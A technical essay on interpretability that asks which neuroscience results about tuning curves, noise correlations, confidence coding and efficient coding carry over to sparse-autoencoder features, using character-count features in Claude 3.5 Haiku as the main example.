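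The tuning curves determine the geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. Rotating a set of responses can change every neuron's tuning curve while keeping all the distances between responses the same. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe each tuning curve as a projection of the responses onto one axis, and many sets of axes can describe the same responses. The distances show how well a readout could separate two stimuli, but not whether a few neurons or many carry the difference.

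If feature activations replace firing rates in the formula, the result usually depends on the dictionary, because a change of dictionary is not usually a rotation and so changes the distances between activations. The table below compares points on the circle with the point at 0° for three dictionaries that all reconstruct the circle perfectly. The dictionary with eight features uses the sparsest exact code.

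| Angle from the 0° point | Distance between activation vectors | Four features | Four features, 0° split into two copies | Eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 |

With four features, the opposite side of the circle appears no further away than a point at 90°. With eight, a point at 45° also appears as far away as the opposite side. Two points that activate entirely different features appear equally distant wherever they lie on the manifold, if the features have the same activations. The split also distorts the circle unevenly, since the distance from 0° to 90° shrinks to 1.22 but the distance from 90° to 180° stays at 1.41. Scaling the copies to their peaks would increase the first distance to 1.73.

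Narrow tuning curves have the same effect in neural populations. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the result a "splitter" code, in which the responses to orientations 30° apart may be as distant as the responses to orientations 90° apart. With broad tuning curves, the distance keeps growing over a wider range of angles. This difference is a property of the neurons in a brain and could affect what other neurons compute from their responses, while in an SAE it can come from the dictionary size.

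The distances between reconstructions avoid this problem. If $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in feature $i$'s activation between two inputs, the squared distance is

$$\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_1 - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_2 \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} \Delta z_i\,\Delta z_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j).$$

The distance between raw activations omits every term with $i \neq j$, which is equivalent to assuming that all decoder directions are perpendicular. This assumption is reasonable for neurons but a poor approximation for the character-count features, whose decoder directions overlap.

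If the reconstruction errors for two inputs have lengths $e_1$ and $e_2$, the distance between their reconstructions differs from the distance between their activation vectors by at most $e_1 + e_2$. For opposite points on a circle of radius 1, the reconstructions would be between 1.9 and 2.1 apart for any dictionary with errors no longer than 0.05. The analyst can calculate the geometry of the average reconstructions from the activation profiles and decoder directions, as long as the profiles keep their original scale, because the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their features' activations.

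Bhalla and colleagues argue that if an SAE reconstructs well, its activations must preserve the geometry of the model's representations. They do in the sense that the decoder can recover the geometry, so the reconstructions keep it. But measuring distances or correlations between the activations themselves may give a different geometry for each dictionary.

### A rule for changes of dictionary

The four results follow a common rule. A readout result about neurons carries over to features if it stays the same when one dictionary replaces another that reconstructs the activation vectors equally well. Anything calculated from the reconstruction alone is guaranteed to stay the same, such as the sum of decoder directions, the accuracy of a linear probe on the reconstruction and the distances between points. The number of features, their preferred values, the widths of their profiles and the weights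 of a fitted readout may change.

"Equally well" has to mean equally well for the variable in question. An SAE's reconstruction error averages over everything in the activations, and one variable may contribute little. If the year accounted for 1% of the variance, an SAE could pass Bhalla and colleagues' threshold of 85% and still lose the year entirely. Two dictionaries with the same total error might therefore represent the year very differently. The analyst should measure the error along the manifold, for example by comparing the average reconstruction for each year with the average activation vector.

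Some quantities may stay the same across dictionaries even though nothing in the definition of an SAE requires it. The character-count features, for example, had similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. Such a quantity can pass the test for the dictionaries that the researchers compared, but it might still differ in the next one. The eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues used for one layer of GPT-2 would allow a wider test, if that layer represents a suitable variable.

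One objection to the rule is that if the surviving results depend only on the reconstruction, and a good reconstruction is nearly the same as the activation vector, an analyst could skip the SAE and study the vector. This is often the better choice for measuring a variable the analyst already knows about. But Gurnee and colleagues found the right variables only after looking at the features. They learned from the features that the model tracks line width separately, and does so on the line-break tokens, where they had not thought to look.

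Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not clearly tell them apart by reading examples of text that activated them. The differences became clear when they plotted the features' activations on text with known line widths. From the features they learned what to measure, and the geometry of the activation vectors then gave them a simpler description of how the model counts.

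## Readout results that rest on noise or on limited resources

Some well-known results about neural populations assume that spikes are random, or that an animal has a limited number of neurons and spikes. Theorists have used these assumptions to work out how broad tuning curves should be, which noise correlations do harm, and how neurons should divide up a range of values. A network's activations contain no spikes, and the analyst sets the dictionary size, so each result needs a separate check. (The calculations about features in this section are derivations, not published results.)

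### How wide a tuning curve should be

Narrowing every tuning curve in a population has two opposite effects. Each active neuron becomes more informative because its curve is steeper, but fewer neurons are active for any one stimulus. As Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed, the balance depends on how many variables the population represents. For $D$ variables, evenly spread neurons and independent noise, the Fisher information about each variable changes with the tuning width $\sigma$ as

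$$J \propto \sigma^{D-2}.$$

The number of active neurons is proportional to $\sigma^D$, and each neuron's squared slope is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. With one variable, halving the width $\sigma$ leaves half as many neurons active but makes each four times as informative, so $J$ doubles. With two variables, a quarter as many neurons are active, so $J$ stays the same. With three, an eighth as many are active, so $J$ halves.

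For one variable, the formula favours infinitely narrow curves, which would leave most stimuli without any active neuron. Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, corrected this by minimising the mean squared error of the readout instead. They considered $N$ neurons with preferred values around a circle and separated two kinds of error. Local errors are small shifts caused by noise, and Fisher information accounts for them. Threshold errors are large ones, which occur when a noisy response resembles the response to a distant value, or when no neuron fires and the readout has to guess. Their approximation is

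$$\text{MSE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\alpha N} + \beta\, e^{-\gamma\mu N\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the expected number of spikes at a curve's peak, $\beta$ is the squared error of a random guess, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the shape of the curves and, for $\alpha$, on $\mu$. The exponential is the probability that the whole population stays silent.

The best width is then proportional to $\log N/N$, whereas Fisher information alone gives $1/N$. With bell-shaped curves and $\mu = 1$, the formula gives a best width of 17° for 64 neurons and 2.8° for 640. If the width shrank in proportion to $1/N$, it would be 1.7° for 640 neurons. Kim and colleagues confirmed the $\log N/N$ scaling in simulations of 64 to 2,048 neurons. In *Optimal decoding of dynamic stimuli encoded by heterogeneous populations of spiking neurons*, Harel, Meir and Opper (2018) similarly warn that Fisher information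 can be a poor guide to the best code when a readout has little time to collect spikes.

Neither result determines how wide features should be, because both assume that each unit adds its own noise. If features reconstruct a vector accurately, they have the same $J$ regardless of their number or width. This is true for a manifold of any dimension, so the exponent $D-2$ has no counterpart for these features.

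ReLU features can still fail to respond, because their fixed offset keeps them at zero for short vectors. The eight features that each cover 135° of a circle with a radius of 1 do not respond to vectors shorter than 0.38. If 24 features overlap in the same proportion, each covers 45° and the cut-off rises to 0.92, so a vector 10% shorter than usual would activate none of them at any angle. Variation in vector length therefore limits how narrow ReLU features can usefully be. Unlike a chance absence of spikes, this failure recurs whenever the same text does, and a readout of the activation vector could still recover the angle.

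### Population size and correlated noise

With independent noise and a fixed tuning width, $J$ grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If the curves instead narrow optimally as neurons are added, precision grows faster. In Kim and colleagues' formula, going from 64 neurons to 640 reduces the mean squared error by a factor of about 65. Once a dictionary reconstructs the vector well, adding features does not reduce the error, so these scaling results do not apply to feature families.

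Results about correlated noise carry over to features better, because context variability supplies a covariance matrix to apply them to. Hu and colleagues prove the sign rule for tuning curves of any shape. Under this rule, noise correlations increase Fisher information if they have the opposite sign to the signal correlation for every pair of neurons. Here, two neurons have a positive signal correlation if their tuning curves slope the same way at the current stimulus. Noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlation reduce information, but the theorem guarantees this only when they are weak.

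Two units are enough to show why strong correlations differ. If their tuning curves have slopes $a$ and $b$, and each has noise variance $v$ with correlation $\rho$, then

$$J = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{v(1-\rho^2)}.$$

For two units with slopes of 1 and 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, independent noise gives $J = 1.25$, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 2.33. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.00, as the sign rule predicts, but $J$ returns to 1.25 at a correlation of 0.8 and rises to 1.84 at 0.9. When two units share nearly all their noise, a readout can remove most of it by subtracting one response from the other.

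Mahuas and colleagues found both effects in recordings from rat retinas. Neighbouring cells had similar positive noise correlations in response to drifting gratings, a flickering checkerboard and moving disks, but their signal correlations changed with the stimulus. The noise correlations generally reduced information about the checkerboard. They increased information about the disks, even though signal and noise correlations had the same sign, because the two were about equally strong.

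Correlated noise can also help or hurt readout from the same pair of features, depending on the angle. In the earlier family of eight with activations $2 + \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ on the noisy circle, the features at 0° and 45° have a noise correlation of 0.71. At an angle of 22.5°, one profile falls as the other rises, so shared noise is easy to tell from a change in angle. Treating the noise as independent would give $J = 29$, but the true value is 100. At 112.5°, both profiles fall together, and the same assumption would give 171, while the true value is still 100.

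Ignoring the correlations among all eight features gives 400 instead of 100, but an analyst who tested only neighbouring features at angles between their peaks would conclude that correlations help. Tests of pairs were also misleading for Klam and colleagues' motion detectors.

The sign rule can therefore still predict whether shuffling measured activations will raise or lower $J$, provided the analyst leaves out redundant features so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. It is of little use for designing a better dictionary, because an SAE's encoder weights determine both the profiles and the shared noise, so changing one usually changes the other. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, vary the noise correlations while keeping the tuning curves and variances fixed, and the retina can do something similar because electrical connections between cells add shared noise.

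Hu and colleagues also give conditions under which correlated noise does no harm. A feature family could meet them in the special case where context changes only the length of the vector. Any two features with zero offsets and non-parallel directions would then determine the angle exactly while both were active, because changing the length would not change the ratio of their activations. No choice of dictionary removes noise along the circle, which Moreno-Bote identified as the kind that limits information.

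### Sharper responses with no extra information

Pouget et al. (1999) conclude in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* that whether sharper tuning makes a code better depends on the covariance of the noise, although neuroscientists have often assumed that sharper tuning is better.

In simulations of the primary visual cortex, two networks received about the same amount of information about a bar's orientation, and their cortical cells ended up with equally narrow tuning curves. One network's input was already fairly narrow, while the other's was broad and connections among the cortical cells sharpened it. The sharpening network carried less than a sixth as much information, with a threshold of 1.4° compared with 0.6°. The connections that sharpened its tuning also created harmful correlations.

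In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the representation of the character count becomes sharper over the first four layers. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each layer and compared the probe directions for different counts. With each layer, the similarity between probes fell off more steeply around each count, and the ringing became stronger. They suggest that the sharpening helps the model estimate the count. Adding heads from the second layer raises the estimate's $R^2$ from 0.93 to 0.97, which cuts the typical error by about a third.

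The sharpening accompanies the improvement in $R^2$ but need not cause it. Heads in the second layer use the lengths of earlier tokens again and combine them with the first layer's estimate, so they may add information about the count. The $R^2$ also depends on the readout, which picks the count whose probe gives the highest score, so some of the gain could come from making existing information easier for that readout to use. Fitting a more flexible readout to the first layer's heads alone could test this. If it also reached 0.97, the extra heads would mainly have made the information more accessible.

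A small example shows that a layer can produce both sharpening and ringing without any new information. Suppose it reads the angle from the noisy circle and writes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta,\; \cos 2\theta,\; \sin 2\theta).$$

The similarity of two vectors falls to one half when their angles differ by 60° on the circle, but by only 39° on the new curve. On the new curve, it then drops to −0.56 at about 104° and rises back to zero at 180°. But the layer copies the error in the angle along with the angle, so the threshold is still 5.7°.

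The sharper curve can still help protect the information it carries. If unrelated features then add interference with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the threshold rises to 8.1° on the original circle but only to 6.8° on the new curve, where neighbouring angles are further apart. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' view that the extra dimensions help keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise. The neuroscience result therefore carries over to networks. Sharper responses don't show that a later layer has more precise information about the count, though they may help preserve the information it has.

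### Response size and confidence

A readout may need the reliability of an estimate as well as its value. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) describes Ma and colleagues' 2006 theory that the variability of neurons is part of how the brain represents uncertainty. Populations that work this way are called probabilistic population codes.

The simplest version uses independent Poisson neurons with evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves. If neuron $i$ prefers the value $s_i$ and fires $r_i$ spikes, and all stimulus values are equally likely beforehand, then the probable values of the stimulus form a bell curve with

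$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

Which neurons fire determines the estimate, and the total number of spikes determines its uncertainty. Each spike is a separate piece of evidence, so more spikes make the estimate more certain. With a tuning width of 20°, 16 spikes give a standard deviation of 5° and 64 spikes give 2.5°.

This formula fails for features because their activations are not counts of independent events. The scale of the activations is also partly a convention, yet doubling every activation would halve the variance the formula gives for the same vector.

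Gurnee and colleagues use vector length as a measure of confidence in the count, though they list how the model handles uncertainty in its counting among the questions they did not study. This use might still be right without Poisson noise, because a longer vector gives a more reliable estimate if the interference has a fixed size. On the circle, interference of 0.1 produces an error of 5.7° at length 1 and about 11.5° at length 0.5. But if context makes the signal and the interference grow together, length does not indicate reliability.

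The closest test so far, in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), used prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two weekdays, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the prompts became less certain, the activation vectors at the final full stop moved inwards along the line for one day, rather than around the ring towards the other. When the prompt favoured the other day, between 76% and 95% of the vectors lay along that day's line, and these moved outwards as the stated confidence increased.

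This supports the idea that length can represent confidence. It also argues against the possibility that the network simply averages the vectors for the two days in proportion to their probabilities, because an uncertain prompt would then produce a vector between the two lines. However, the experiment varied the uncertainty expressed in the text, whereas uncertainty about a character count would come from the network's own errors. Weekdays are also separate categories, while neighbouring counts differ by very little.

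For the character count, an analyst could group tokens with the same true count by the length of their vector in the count subspace, then measure the readout error in each group. The true count should be held fixed because length may vary along the curve for other reasons. If shorter vectors had larger errors, length would carry information about reliability. To test whether the model uses that information, the analyst could shorten the vector without changing its direction and check whether the line-break prediction becomes less certain. Length might also indicate whether the count matters, since much text has no fixed line width.

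This test should use the activation vector rather than total feature activity, because a ReLU's fixed offset exaggerates changes in the vector's length. With the eight 135° features, halving the length of a vector that points along one decoder direction reduces total activity to about 9% of its previous value.

According to *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, the average spike count represents the feature, and variation in gain, the factor that scales a neuron's responses, represents how reliable the feature is. A deterministic network has no such variation across repeated runs on the same input, so any equivalent would have to use differences between units or tokens within a single run.

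### More neurons for common values

Animals see some stimuli far more often than others. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, a sensory system should devote its limited resources to the values that matter most, which are usually the common ones. In *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2018) worked out how a population with a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average spike rate should do this.

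They described the population by the density of neurons along the variable, $d(s)$, and their peak firing rates, $g(s)$. Tuning curves become narrower where neurons are denser, so that neighbours keep the same overlap. With Poisson noise, Fisher information is then approximately proportional to $d(s)^2 g(s)$. If $p(s)$ is how often each value occurs, the best density depends on the goal:

$$d(s) \propto p(s) \quad \text{or} \quad d(s) \propto p(s)^{1/2}.$$

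If a population of neurons maximises a lower bound on mutual information, all neurons have the same peak rate, and values eight times as common get eight times as many neurons per unit of the variable. If it instead minimises the average squared discrimination threshold, neurons for common values have lower peak rates than neurons for rare ones, and values eight times as common get only 2.8 times as many neurons per unit.

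An SAE has a different goal, which leads to a different density. Suppose the activation vector moves at a constant speed along a curve and only one feature can be active at a time. Features at density $d$ are $1/d$ apart, so the average squared distance to the nearest one is $1/(12d^2)$. The reconstruction error is approximately

$$E = \int \frac{p(s)}{12\,d(s)^2}\,ds, \qquad \text{with} \quad \int d(s)\,ds = N.$$

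In the best allocation, adding a feature reduces the error by the same amount wherever it goes. This makes $p(s)/d(s)^3$ constant, so

$$d(s) \propto p(s)^{1/3}.$$

Values eight times as common should therefore get only twice as many features. Suppose nine features cover two stretches of equal length, and values in the first are eight times as common as values in the second. Dividing the features in proportion to frequency, with eight on the first stretch and one on the second, produces more than three times the error of a six-three split. The extra features on the common stretch reduce the error only slightly because it is already small there. Engineers use the same reasoning when they choose how to round a continuous signal to a limited number of levels.

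The exponent depends on the sparsity constraint and the shape of the manifold. On a surface it is one half instead of one third. On a curve that twists through many dimensions, two neighbouring features can interpolate between their directions, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power of the spacing. Feature density is then proportional to $p^{1/5}$, and values eight times as common get only about 1.5 times as many features. On a circle, where two features can reconstruct every point exactly, a penalty on the sum of activations makes the exponent one third again.

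No published work appears to have tested any of these exponents for SAEs. Amil and colleagues trained an autoencoder on sounds, and it placed more units at common frequencies, which is consistent with any positive exponent. A sharper test would keep the network fixed and train dictionaries on the same activations in different proportions. If one stretch of a manifold were made eight times as common as another, it should have 8, 2.8, 2 or 1.5 times as many features per unit length, depending on the rule. Ten features would be too few to distinguish the last two ratios, so the experiment would need a manifold tiled by many features.

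The general idea of efficient coding carries over to sparse autoencoders, since a dictionary that minimises average error should also favour common values. Ganguli and Simoncelli derive their exponents from Poisson noise and a limit on spikes, so those exponents do not apply to sparse autoencoders.

### Why the character ranges widen

Features for high character counts cover wider ranges than those for low counts. How often each count appears in the dictionary's training text could explain this, but so could several properties of the network itself.

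Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening of feature ranges to number perception. In many experiments on number perception, the uncertainty of an estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number, so 10 and 12 are about as hard to tell apart as 20 and 24. If feature ranges followed this rule exactly, a feature starting at 45 characters should end at about 71, given a neighbour that covers 35 to 55. The one they describe ends at about 65 and is no wider than that neighbour. These ranges are rounded and come from only two features, but they don't support a strictly proportional rule.

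Errors in counting could also widen the profiles. If the model adds up token lengths with a small independent error for each token, the total error grows with the square root of the count. An activation profile averages over tokens with the same true count, so this error would blur the profiles more at high counts, even if each feature responded to an equally narrow range of the model's estimate of the count.

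The table compares the relative widths that these explanations predict. The frequencies in the dictionary's training text are unknown, so the frequency rows use the researchers' test text instead, which has line widths from 15 to 150 characters. If each line width covered the same amount of text, a count of 20 would be about eight times as common as a count of 120, because only the longest lines reach 120.

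| Explanation | Count 20 | Count 40 | Count 80 | Count 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, two active features ($p^{1/5}$) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Frequency, one active feature ($p^{1/3}$) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Frequency, neurons maximising information ($p$) | 1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Counting error (square root of count) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Number perception (proportional to count) | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

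The counting-error row shows the relative size of the blur, so a feature with a wide range of its own would widen less. The frequency rows would also change with real training text. Many emails and source files wrap at 70 to 80 characters, so the lower counts would be about equally common and the higher ones suddenly rarer. Frequency would then predict nearly constant widths up to about 70 characters and a rapid increase after that.

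Some of the widening seems to exist before anyone trains a dictionary, since Gurnee and colleagues' supervised probes also respond to wider ranges at higher counts. This evidence is inconclusive because the probes' training text had the same shortage of high counts. The curve of average activation vectors is better evidence, because the frequency of a count does not directly affect it. The researchers compared the curve's principal components with a set of regular waves, which treat every position alike. The waves explained up to 10% less variance than the components, and they link this gap to the widening. Part of the gap might arise because the waves suit a closed loop rather than a line with two ends.

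A change in the curve would affect the dictionary even if all counts were equally common. If the activation vector moves a distance $v(s)$ for each extra character, the one-feature rule becomes

$$d(s) \propto \big(p(s)\,v(s)^2\big)^{1/3}.$$

Halving the distance per character would make the ranges about 1.6 times as wide, so frequency in the dictionary's training text is probably not the whole explanation. But the network also learned from text in which high counts were rarer, and that could have shaped the curve too.

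Besides training a dictionary on equally common counts, as suggested earlier, two measurements would help separate these causes. The distance between average vectors at neighbouring counts would show how much of the widening comes from the curve. An analyst could also plot each feature against the model's estimate of the count, taken from the nearest point on the curve, instead of against the true count. If the ranges then had equal widths, the widening would come from errors in counting.

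Calendar years could test the comparison with number perception. They have no natural zero, and some years appear in text far more often than others. If frequency controls feature widths, the narrowest features should be at the years mentioned most often rather than at the start of the range.
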